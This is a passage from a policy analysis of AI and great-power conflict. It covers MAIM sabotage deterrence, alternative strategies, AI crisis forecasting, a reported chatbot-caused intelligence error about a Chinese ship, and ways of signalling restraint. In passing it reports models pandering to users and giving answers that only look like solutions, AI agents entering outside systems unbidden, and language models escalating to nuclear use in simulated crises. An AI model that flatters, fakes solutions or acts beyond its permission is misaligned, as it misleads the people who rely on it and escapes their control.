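Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent every race. A state determined to build superintelligence would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. The resulting delay would be valuable if governments used it to reach an agreement, but much less valuable if they used it to prepare for war.

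### Willingness to attack and the risk of a wider war

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would carry out a threat against American AI. They read the 2018 American nuclear posture review as saying that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. A missile attack on a data centre would be even more provocative. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Most people also regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage, and that would have to change before the threat of an attack seemed natural.

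Hendrycks and Khoja think it will change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They add that intelligence agencies and military cyber units already routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. This makes the lower steps of MAIM believable but does not show that a president would order a missile strike.

They also argue that a state seeking total dominance through superintelligence is the aggressor and that a rival who sabotages it acts in self-defence. The state that owned the sabotaged data centre would surely see the saboteur as the aggressor. If both governments think they are defending themselves, each will feel entitled to escalate.

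Hendrycks and Khoja hope to control this danger with agreed steps and constant communication. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want states to build data centres in rural areas, according to AI Frontiers, so that an attack need not kill civilians. These measures would help, but India and Pakistan also tried to limit their attacks in May 2025, and each sometimes surprised the other. They had long experience of fighting each other, whereas the United States and China have never had to judge whether a cyberattack on an AI laboratory was a proportionate reply to a training run.

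Arnold expects Schelling's spiral of fear to arise here too, because each government may think that the other will attack once superintelligence seems close, and that the victim will lose the race. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before an attack might be able to prevent it, so the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to move quickly and secretly. He and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

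In Hendrycks and Khoja's view, a state that hardens its AI projects and refuses to negotiate confirms that it has hostile intentions. But a state that feared sabotage would also harden its projects and might refuse to show inspectors their weakest points. A rival that took this as proof of aggression could start a war with a state that was only trying to protect itself.

Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could reject MAIM by hardening and hiding its AI projects and promising massive retaliation for any attack on them. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on red lines. It would also keep a decisive American victory possible. The comment in defence of MAIM calls such a promise "effective hardening" and accepts that it could work, although it would be destabilising.

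### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

MAIM requires a state to attack a rival that has so far only worked on computers in its own territory, whereas mutual assured destruction requires a state to act only after someone has attacked it. Mazarr says MAIM inverts the logic that kept the peace in the Cold War, when each side was safe because neither could gain by striking first.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
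|---|---|---|
| Act that brings a response | A nuclear attack | A race for superintelligence |
| Timing of the response | After the attack | Before the race succeeds |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Both sides' cities | Both sides' AI projects |
| Effect of better protection | Safer missiles make deterrence stronger | Safer data centres make it weaker |
| How long the threat lasts | As long as the nuclear forces can survive an attack | Until the rival has superintelligence |

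Timing matters most in a crisis. A president with submarines at sea can wait for more information because he will still be able to retaliate later, but under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a president who waits may lose the chance to act.

During the Cold War, both superpowers became safer by making their missiles harder to destroy. MAIM would instead have states leave their AI projects exposed and treat a well-protected project as a threat. Companies would find this hard to accept, since they also have to keep out criminals and commercial spies.

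Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction, but they think critics are wrong to measure it against that system, which has itself worked despite straining some of its own assumptions. They compare MAIM to the American effort to prevent Iran from getting nuclear weapons, and say it needs to work only for some years, until states can build something more stable. But this comparison is hardly reassuring. The threat of attack did not persuade Iran to give up its programme, even though Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, so the United States bombed it.

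Some of Wildeford and Delaney's objections do not apply to MAIM. They warn that a state might be unable to trace an attack by a swarm of AI agents, or to retaliate after one. According to the comment in defence of MAIM, the threat is to AI projects and does not have to be carried out with AI. A missile strike on a data centre would be easy to trace, and a state whose AI project had been sabotaged could still sabotage its rival's.

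### Knowing who was responsible

Mutual assured destruction requires a state to know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not, since the risk of sabotage can discourage a project no matter who would carry out the sabotage.

Deterrence by denial can work even when the saboteur is unknown. An investor who expects a factory to burn down will not build it, even if he doesn't know who the arsonist will be. But a state that wants its sabotage to serve as a warning has to let the victim know who did it, why, and what would make it stop. If a training run fails mysteriously, its owner may learn only that it failed. Suppose ordinary faults ruin 10% of training runs and sabotage ruins another 2%. Sabotage then causes only one in six failures, and most engineers would look for a fault first.

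The saboteur could admit what it had done, perhaps in a private message, but that would give its victim a clear reason to retaliate. Covert sabotage is the step least likely to start a war, but it is also the least likely to make a rival understand that it has crossed a line. As a state escalates, its attacks become easier to understand and more dangerous.

The victim also needs to know who was responsible if it wants to deter the next attack. Mueller argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that covert attacks are hard to punish. A government under pressure to respond may also blame the wrong state. Russia, for example, might sabotage an American project and make China look guilty. Hendrycks and Khoja think states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals or stealing their best models.

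In a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, participants played senior officials who had to advise the president after a massive cyberattack that the government was struggling to trace. RAND ran the scenario four times with different people. The designers wrote the uncertainty into the game, so it can't show how hard real attacks would be to trace, but it puts participants in the position that MAIM's critics fear.

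In 2026, AI agents entered outside systems without being told to, so an intrusion may not be the work of a state. A state that committed sabotage could therefore claim that its agent had escaped.

### Riding out a rival's lead

Mueller, who helped write the RAND commentary against MAIM, published an alternative with Frelinger in April 2026, called the Rideout strategy. It relies on the resilient AI industry and the defences against a rival's new weapons described above. The strategy is meant to help the United States avoid a strategic disaster however AI develops, even if a rival leads for a time, and keep as many options as possible afterwards.

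The idea comes from the developments that made the superpowers' nuclear rivalry more stable, such as the secure second strike, the most familiar example. A country that could survive a rival's lead in AI would likewise have less need to act in a hurry.

Suppose a state that got AGI first could gain 5 units a month from its rival until the rival learned to counter its new weapons. If that took two years, the lead would be worth 120 units. If the rival had prepared well and needed only six months, the lead would be worth 30. Good preparation would therefore reduce both the gain from racing and the danger of coming second.

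This works only if the slower state gets those six months. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a state with superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than other states could counter them, and might overcome nuclear deterrence. If it could disarm its rival in the first month, the rival's plans for the sixth month would be useless. Rideout therefore depends heavily on the slower state's nuclear forces surviving the early part of its rival's lead, which Fearon expects and Pimpale doubts.

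Mazarr proposes a related approach he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its whole society for disruption. Preparation would range from better cybersecurity to training people to keep essential services running after an attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and to advance faster in some fields than in others. In biology, for instance, scientists would still have to test what AI discovered. He thinks terrorists using AI, or AI that escapes control, may be more pressing threats than a sudden bid for world power.

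If Mazarr is wrong about the pace, his proposal has the same weakness as Rideout. A promise not to attack would also be hardest to believe when one side was about to gain a large advantage. He accepts that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he relies mainly on resilience.

Preparations to survive an attack can also frighten a rival, as American missile defences have long worried Russia and China. The United States might bury its data centres and build weapons to counter Chinese AI purely to protect itself, but China could not be sure of that.

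### What both sides would have to believe

Each proposal would keep the peace only if both governments held certain beliefs. The table lists the main ones.

| Proposal | Beliefs about advanced AI | Beliefs about attacks and intentions |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Superintelligence would bring domination or disaster, and others can recognise the approach to it in time | Rivals will sabotage a race, probably with success, and will leave safer projects alone |
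| MIRI's earlier red lines | The danger is great enough to give up some benefits of AI now | Rivals can see large chip factories and data centres and would attack them if necessary |
| Rideout | Coming second is survivable | An attack on AI projects would achieve little, and the other side's preparations are defensive |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Progress will be gradual and uneven | The other side will keep its promise not to attack, or could gain little by breaking it |

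MAIM works only if both governments fear coming second so much that they would risk war to avoid it, whereas Rideout works only if they think they could live with it. A leader convinced of one view will probably not be convinced of the other.

The two strategies would also clash if different states adopted them. Suppose the United States followed Rideout and hardened its data centres against attack, while China followed MAIM. Under Hendrycks and Khoja's rules, China could take the hardening as a sign that the United States was seeking dominance, and might feel it had to attack before the work was complete.

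Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay there. If this is right, neither government is now afraid enough to make MAIM's threats believable. A state can start on Rideout without its rival's agreement and without first persuading anyone that superintelligence is near.

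A sudden advance in AI could change these beliefs within weeks. Threats of sabotage would then become more credible, but so would fears of a preventive attack. A government that waited until then to protect its data centres and develop new defences would probably be too late, because that work takes years.

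## Whether AI makes leaders' expectations more accurate

Governments already use AI to work out what rivals are doing and might do next, so AI can change what leaders expect from a conflict as well as how armies fight. If leaders on both sides had the same accurate expectations, war through misjudgment would be less likely, though the motive for preventive attack would remain.

### Kreps's case for a fast and open race

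Sarah Kreps makes the most hopeful argument in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. She argues that a fast, visible race would shorten the "pre-AGI zone", the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. She expects AGI to serve mainly as a tool for prediction and planning. A government considering a blockade could use it to estimate how the rival's public would react, whether the rival would retaliate through a proxy, and how sanctions would affect its own economy.

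Kreps thinks most crises escalate because the two sides misread each other's signals, intentions or limits, not because either wants war. Two governments with opposed aims could therefore still keep the peace if they had similar forecasts of where each move would lead. Kreps thinks the sameness people often complain about in AI writing and art would be useful in a crisis, because rivals' systems would tend to give similar answers. She proposes that governments and companies build their own simulations and agree voluntarily on how to test them, what assumptions to use and how to present the results, since she considers a single system under the United Nations unrealistic.

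Her argument depends most on what she calls a moderate level of transparency, in which rival governments and companies would see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, although code and data could stay secret. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, that it will simulate crises much better than existing tools, and that states will want to take part because they fear a catastrophic mistake. She admits that the last assumption is doubtful, because a state that is open while its rival is secretive may end up worse off, and China might decide that secrecy would give it an advantage in modelling crises or deceiving others.

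Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in the same volume by Kreps and colleagues that speed itself is the danger, because companies in a hurry cut corners on safety. In 2025 the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers got days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes delayed releasing models for many months. Brundage expects armies to feel the same pressure, because a state that adopts AI slowly may fall behind a less careful rival.

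One crisis Brundage fears is a flash war, named after the flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading made American share prices plunge and recover within an hour. Two sides' automated systems, or officers who rely too heavily on AI recommendations, would respond to each other so fast that a conflict would be under way before any leader understood it. Better forecasts would not help much, because nobody would have time to read them. Making the nuclear rivalry safer took many years, and Brundage doubts that rivals would have that long with AI, which could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months.

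An example with invented numbers illustrates their disagreement. If the ambiguous period in a slow race lasts 20 years, and the risk that misjudgment leads to war is 2% each year, the total risk is about 33%. A fast race that shortens the period to five years lowers the total to about 10% if the yearly risk stays at 2%. But if haste raises the yearly risk to 8%, the total is about 34%, roughly the same as in the slow race. Kreps's conclusion therefore holds only if a fast race is not much more dangerous per year than a slow one.

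Transparency would help to keep the yearly risk down, but states that race to be first have good reason to hide what they have. Brundage expects an intermediate degree of transparency by default, since outsiders can estimate how much computing power a country has but can't easily see its algorithms. His timetable is also very different. He predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, the ambiguous period will be short whatever governments do, and they will have little time to set up the shared simulations that Kreps has in mind.

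### When each side has its own model

Kreps acknowledges that AI systems could amplify existing misperceptions if governments treated their output as neutral truth. Her proposal would limit this danger by having rivals use common assumptions. In a real crisis, though, each government would probably trust its own model more and give it secret data that the other side's model lacked. Each model might then forecast victory for its own side, even if both were working correctly.

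Suppose A and B would have even chances in a war if their armies were in the same condition. An army in good condition adds 20 percentage points to its side's chance of winning, and one in poor condition subtracts 20. Each government knows only that its rival's army is equally likely to be in either condition. Each government's inspectors judge its own army correctly three times out of four, so a government that gets a good report puts its chance of winning at 60%. If both armies are in good condition and both governments get good reports, their estimates add up to 120%.

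Now each government acquires an AI system that reads all its maintenance, training and supply records and always assesses its own army correctly. Both raise their estimates of their own chance of winning to 70%, for a total of 140%, although each side's true chance is still 50%. If each expects war losses worth 15% of the prize, there was a deal that both preferred to war before they had AI, and now there is none. Yet over all the possible cases, AI reduces the typical error in each government's forecasts from 22.5 points to 20. Each government's better knowledge of its own army causes both the improvement in accuracy and the larger disagreement.

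If the systems could also judge the rival's army, both estimates would return to 50%. AI is therefore more likely to bring governments' forecasts together when it helps them understand each other than when it helps them understand themselves. Fey and Ramsay's argument implies that A should also lower its estimate if B stands firm. But a forecast that A's staff produced before the crisis would not reflect B's response unless someone ran it again.

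Forecasts can agree and still be wrong, for example if both governments rely on models trained on much the same public text. A shared mistake about who would win need not prevent a deal. If both wrongly believe that A has a 70% chance of winning, their estimates of their own chances still add up to 100%, and any deal that reflects those odds is better for both than war. A shared mistake is much more dangerous if both wrongly believe that whoever strikes first could destroy the other's nuclear forces.

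Officials can also get the forecast they want by running a model repeatedly. *The Prompt War* (2025), an experiment on how language models decide whether to intervene in a war, put each version of its scenario to the models 100 times because their answers vary. Suppose a model's estimates of the chance of victory average 50% and typically vary by about 10 points. An official who runs it ten times and reports only the best result will report about 65% on average. If officials on both sides do this, their estimates will add up to about 130%, even though the models are identical and unbiased.

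The models may also be biased. Brundage notes that AI systems readily pander to their users' biases and sometimes, instead of solving a problem, produce an answer that people are likely to accept as a solution. A leader prone to overconfidence might prefer such a system to a general who disagreed with him, and could mistake its agreement for independent support for his view.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

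Kreps hopes that rivals' simulations would give similar results. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) offers some evidence on this, although its subject is how language models reason about war. Payne had three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play national leaders in a nuclear crisis, with no human players. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

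The two fictional states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announced what they intended to do and secretly chose one of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both actions took effect simultaneously. The side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to how much further it had gone, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that made them more extreme, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

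Every game included nuclear signalling, such as alerts and posturing. In 95% of games, at least one side crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Threats of strategic nuclear strikes occurred in 76% of games. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
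|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These figures may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Threatening a strategic strike ranks above tactical use on the scale, so a model that went straight to the threat would seem to count as having used tactical weapons even if it fired nothing. The figures for all-out war also need care, because the models did not always choose that outcome. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 never did, but the accident rule twice raised its less extreme choices to that level.

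No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Threats rarely worked. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The rules help explain these results. A model that backed down while its opponent escalated lost territory, and territory decided who won. Fighting weakened both sides' forces, but the score did not include dead citizens or ruined cities, the losses that make nuclear war so frightening to real governments. Some scenarios also included the line "this opportunity may not come again". Payne reports that the models reasoned about closing windows of opportunity in every game about a shift in power, but this is unsurprising given such a prompt.

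The outcome of a simulated crisis depended heavily on which models played it. In a scenario about a threatened alliance, Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in the same scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. If Washington simulated a crisis with one of these models and Beijing used another, they could get very different forecasts from the same facts. Kreps's common rules for inputs and outputs would not remove this difference, because it comes from the models.

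Even a single model can behave differently when it faces a deadline. In games without one, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold 17% of the time and lost every match against the other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75% of its games. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, a government that tested a model only on crises without deadlines might learn little about what it would advise under one.

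The games can't show how often human leaders would use nuclear weapons. The models had no families or cities to lose, and Payne suggests they may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also raises the opposite possibility, that people have avoided nuclear war partly by luck and that their restraint is weaker than it looks. Twenty-one games are too few for firm statistics, and newer models have replaced the three he used. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control.

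In an earlier experiment in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts by giving both the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and did not adjust properly to different kinds of opponent. A government that used such a model to simulate its rival's leaders might wrongly expect them to escalate, and might decide to strike first.

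### How good AI forecasts are and how people use them

Payne's models also had to forecast each other's moves. On a scale from −95 to 1,000, Claude's forecasts in games without a deadline missed by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Payne considers the forecasts generally accurate, but some of the worst errors came when accuracy mattered most. In one game, Claude was close to victory on the second-to-last turn. It read GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness and forecast a nuclear demonstration at most, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, yet still forecast restraint just before the attack.

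High average accuracy can hide such failures because most moves in a crisis resemble the ones before them. If an enemy attacks on one day in a thousand, someone who predicts peace every day will be right 99.9% of the time but will never warn of an attack.

Language models have become good at forecasting ordinary events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test of predictions about events that have not yet happened. Forecasts are graded by Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In results published in October 2025 and adjusted for question difficulty, the best model scored 0.101 and a group of expert human forecasters scored 0.081. The models already did better than ordinary members of the public, and they have improved since.

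Such tests provide little evidence of how well a model forecasts wars between nuclear powers, because these wars are too rare to check forecasts against. Suppose one model estimates the risk of nuclear war at 1% a year and another at 2%. The chance of going 80 years without one is about 45% on the first estimate and 20% on the second, so the whole history of the nuclear age is only about twice as likely on the first. A government choosing between these models would have to judge them mainly on their record with other questions.

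Accurate advice helps only if people use it sensibly. They may trust a machine's advice too much, which psychologists call automation bias, or too little, which they call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares participants from the United States Military Academy with members of the public, and finds that military training is associated with better-calibrated views of AI and less automation bias. The paper concludes that training can reduce the bias. This is encouraging, because research on crises has often treated such biases as innate and hard to change. But the paper warns that an army's procedures could require officers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case their good judgement would not help much.

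That research concerns how people treat a machine's advice, so it doesn't show that a president with AI advisers would judge a war more accurately. In a better test, experienced officials would play the same crisis with and without AI advice. The researchers would know the balance of forces but hide it from the players, and would record each side's estimate of its chances before and after. If Kreps is right, the advice should bring the two sides' estimates closer to agreement and closer to the truth.

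### The Chinese ship

CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that AI had given the American military a false picture of what China was doing (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). During the war with Iran that spring, an intelligence report that circulated across the military falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to board it.

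Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* traces the error to an analyst working for a special operations command, who asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* adds that officials treated the report as ordinary intelligence. Armed personnel were ready to board and military aircraft were in the air before officials looked more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce the report and called off the operation.

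All of this rests on CNN's four anonymous sources, and only two of them described the boarding party. Other outlets repeated the story without confirming it independently. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not say what the ship was really carrying or where it was going. CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Defense Department told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that it does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to verifying its intelligence rigorously. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", which is one person's opinion about what could have happened.

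If the account is right, the Americans were wrong about what China was shipping. Nothing in it suggests that they had become more confident of winning a war against China. The chatbot's mistake made acting seem worthwhile because leaving the ship alone seemed to mean letting nuclear components through. The incident is therefore evidence that AI can lead a state into a confrontation by mistake, but it doesn't bear on whether private models would persuade two governments that each would win.

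Intelligence agencies made this kind of mistake long before they had chatbots. In 1993 the United States claimed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed the ship for weeks until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such chemicals. China was furious, but no fighting followed. A boarding in 2026 might have ended the same way, although it would have happened during a war, with much less time for diplomacy.

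AI may make such errors more frequent by increasing the number of reports. Suppose one report in 10,000 contains an error this serious, and reviewers catch 99% of them. If analysts produce 100 reports a day, a serious error will get through about once in 27 years. If AI lets them produce 1,000 a day and reviewers catch the same share, one will get through about every three years. Reviewers would probably catch a smaller share, since they would have less time for each report. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to put leading AI models in the hands of three million civilian and military staff. *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, published by The Maritime Executive, reports that CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before and that the services have no joint guidelines for catching them.

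China could also know what the ship was carrying, while the United States could not. If the boarding had gone ahead, Chinese leaders who knew the cargo was harmless would have had to decide whether the Americans had made an honest mistake or invented a pretext. Even if the Americans had truthfully explained that a chatbot misread the manifest, the explanation might have sounded like an excuse.

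## How rivals can reveal AI power and intentions safely

In 1993, an inspection settled a dispute over the cargo of the Chinese ship *Yinhe*. Opening the containers revealed little beyond their contents, so China gave away no secrets. Inspectors who visited an AI project would learn much more. They might confirm that a data centre served banks and hospitals, but they would also see where its power came from and perhaps how its engineers trained their models. The facts that would correct a rival's mistaken estimate would often also show it where to strike or what to copy.

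Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, accepts that openness can make the other side less suspicious but also better able to attack. Suppose a government thinks its rival has a 30% chance of gaining dominance, and that an attack would have a 20% chance of preventing this. Attacking would lower the risk of domination by 6 percentage points. The rival then lets inspectors in. They report that the chance of dominance is only 10%, but they also find the one substation that powers the whole site, so an attack would have a 60% chance of success. Attacking would still lower the risk by 6 points, so the rival's openness has not reduced the incentive to attack. If the inspectors had found that the 30% estimate was right, attacking would have lowered the risk by 18 points, three times as much as before the inspection.

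A state with the kind of resilience that Mueller recommends can be open with less risk. If losing one data centre would barely slow its work, it can show that data centre to a rival without much danger.

### The arms control dead zone

In another chapter of the volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. A technology falls into this zone when outsiders can't tell its military uses from its civilian ones and it is so widespread that inspectors would see secrets unrelated to the agreement they were checking. Nuclear technology is outside the zone because its uses are narrow, so inspectors in a nuclear power station learn almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft. To check how a country was using an AI model, inspectors would probably need its algorithms, its training data and details of its deployment. Vaynman and Volpe expect governments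 to compete rather than reveal that much, even when both sides would gain from restraint.

They therefore propose to leave AI itself alone and to keep the weapons that use it distinct from civilian machines. Technology is making the two harder to distinguish. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life support, so a navy could fit missiles to an AI-guided cargo ship that looked like any other. But governments can still create differences through their own choices. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in remote underground silos to protect them, while space agencies kept liquid-fuelled rockets above ground to lift heavier loads. This made the two easy to tell apart, although neither government had done it to help inspectors.

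Vaynman and Volpe want a cartel of leading states and AI companies to create such differences on purpose. Its members might put cryptographic marks in military AI systems, run them on special chips or separate networks, and require them to explain their decisions in a way that a human could check. The cartel would audit its members and supply advanced military AI only to countries that followed its rules. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that the United States could impose such rules alone, or even together with China, because too many countries and companies can now build capable models.

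Companies might join for commercial reasons. American chemical firms took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments buy a lot of AI, so they could likewise refuse to buy from companies that don't join.

Under this proposal, a mark would prove that a system is military, but states could still leave some military systems unmarked. To find those, auditors would have to search civilian data centres, which is the kind of inspection the cartel was supposed to make unnecessary. The marks would also make military systems easier for an enemy to identify in a war.

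Vaynman and Volpe set strict conditions for the cartel too. Cheating must bring only a small and brief advantage, the first state to reach AGI must not be able to eliminate its rivals, and the rules must not expose company secrets. These conditions mean the cartel would not work where a preventive attack is most likely. It could make AI-guided ships, drones and missiles easier to recognise, but it would do little to reassure a government that feared a rival's superintelligence.

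### When knowing a rival's strength adds to the danger

Openness can be dangerous even if it gives away no targets or secrets. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety reduces performance one for one, and the state that performs better is more likely to win. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of using the technology successfully and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that hurts both states equally. For each state, its own safe victory is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and its rival's safe victory is worth something in between. The more hostile the two states are, the less a rival's victory is worth.

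Emery-Xu and colleagues compare cases where neither state knows even its own capability, where each knows only its own, and where both capabilities are public.

Take two very hostile states, for which a rival's safe victory is worth only 0.1, in a race that the better performer always wins. If the stronger state has a capability of 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Weaker state's capability | Each knows only its own capability | Both capabilities are public |
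|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 47% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 47% | 50% |
| 0.91 | 47% | 90% |

When capabilities are secret, the stronger state knows its own strength but not its rival's, so it takes moderate care. If it learns that its rival is far behind, it can be completely safe. But if the rival turns out to be close, it has to take less care, because the rival will do the same to overtake it.

This result depends on how much luck affects who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the term "decisiveness" for how reliably better performance wins. In a simulation with two very hostile states, they find that public capabilities are safer than private ones when decisiveness is below 6, and more dangerous when it is above 6. At 6, a state that outperforms its rival by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. When luck matters more than that, cutting corners gains little, and openness mainly shows weak states that they have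 no reason to gamble. The risk can be lower, and is never higher, when states don't know even their own capabilities than when each knows only its own, because neither can tell whether cutting corners would be worth the risk.

More transparency therefore lowers the risk when the states are far apart or when luck largely decides the race, but raises it when two hostile states are close and a small lead is likely to win. Vaynman and Volpe expect the United States and China to stay roughly level in AI. If they are right and small leads prove decisive, the fast and open race that Kreps favours could make both countries careless. Nobody knows how decisive the race is, but Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can add to the danger, because states that expect small leads to be decisive will give up more safety to get them.

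Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples include two Soviet announcements from 1957. Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", but did not prove it. Americans who feared they were behind built missiles faster, and by 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, did prove what Soviet rockets could do. The Americans saw that the race was close and launched their own satellite four months later. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it. The missile race also fits the model poorly, because the main danger was a larger nuclear arsenal, not an accident while developing one.

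The model covers only the risk of a technological disaster, not war, so it can't show whether openness would make a preventive attack more or less likely. States in the model can also learn about each other's capability but not each other's safety measures. Two close rivals might have less reason to cut corners on safety if each could see the other taking care.

### Whether a state bent on dominance could fake restraint

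Even if a rival knows exactly how strong a state is, it still has to guess how the state will use that strength. As China gets better evidence of American power, it may want more evidence of American restraint. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could show that it would not threaten other countries' survival, even if AI made it easy to do so.

The main difficulty is that an aggressive state has more reason to look restrained than a restrained one does. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 20, and dominating its rival would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would pay up to 20 for a gesture that averted the war. An aggressive government would pay up to 120, because the gesture would also preserve its chance of dominance. Spending money in advance therefore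 can't prove good intentions, however large the sum, and neither can ongoing costs that a state bears whatever it does.

A penalty for breaking a promise works better. If the penalty is more than 100, even an aggressive government will keep its word. Its rival still won't know which kind of government it faces, but will no longer need to. But the penalty has to be as large as the prize. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries may have no way to punish a state that dominates them.

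Governments also change. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival that is sure of the present government's restraint will still attack if the government is too likely to turn aggressive later. The highest probability the rival will accept is the harm from war divided by the harm from being dominated. If domination would be five times as bad as war, the rival will accept no more than a 20% chance that the government turns aggressive.

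The table applies the test of fakery to measures that Patell and Guest think the United States could start on soon.

| Measure | Could a state bent on dominance fake it? |
|---|---|
| Regular talks and assurances | Yes. They cost almost nothing, although years of contact might reveal a change of aims |
| Appointing officials known for restraint | Yes. It could replace them once it was strong enough |
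| Writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules AI models follow | Mostly. It could retrain the models or keep others in secret |
| Strict, public rules for how government uses AI | Mostly. It could change or ignore them, at some cost to its reputation |
| Chips that block dangerous abilities | Less easily, if rivals could inspect all its chips. The technology may take several years to develop |
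| More reports to Congress on secret weapons | Partly. Congress would know more, but a rival would still see little |
| A law requiring the president to consult Congress before attacking | Partly. A law is harder to reverse than a promise, but a president might find a way around it |

The last of these measures depends on how Congress words the law. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", which it defined as combat involving members of the armed forces for more than a week. An attack by AI-enabled weapons might take less than a week and involve no soldiers. Existing law also has exceptions that could let a president keep most of Congress uninformed about covert attacks indefinitely.

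Some measures could also backfire. If the Defense Department announced special rules for weapons designed by AI, China might conclude that such weapons were coming soon. Mueller adds that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments trust actions over words, so an American government that raced hard to win would struggle to look harmless.

Patell and Guest also describe three more speculative mechanisms that an aggressive state would find harder to fake. One is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States would lose if it broke its word. The United States might keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But a state made rich by AI might not miss them, and a state strong enough to dominate its rival might take them back by force.

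Another mechanism is the active shield, a weapon that its owner can use only in defence. It might fire only after sensors had detected an enemy attack, though its owner could try to trick the sensors. A location lock, such as one that disables a missile when it enters a rival's airspace, would be simpler and harder to fool. But a state that relied on such missiles could not use them to retaliate, so it would give up deterrence by punishment.

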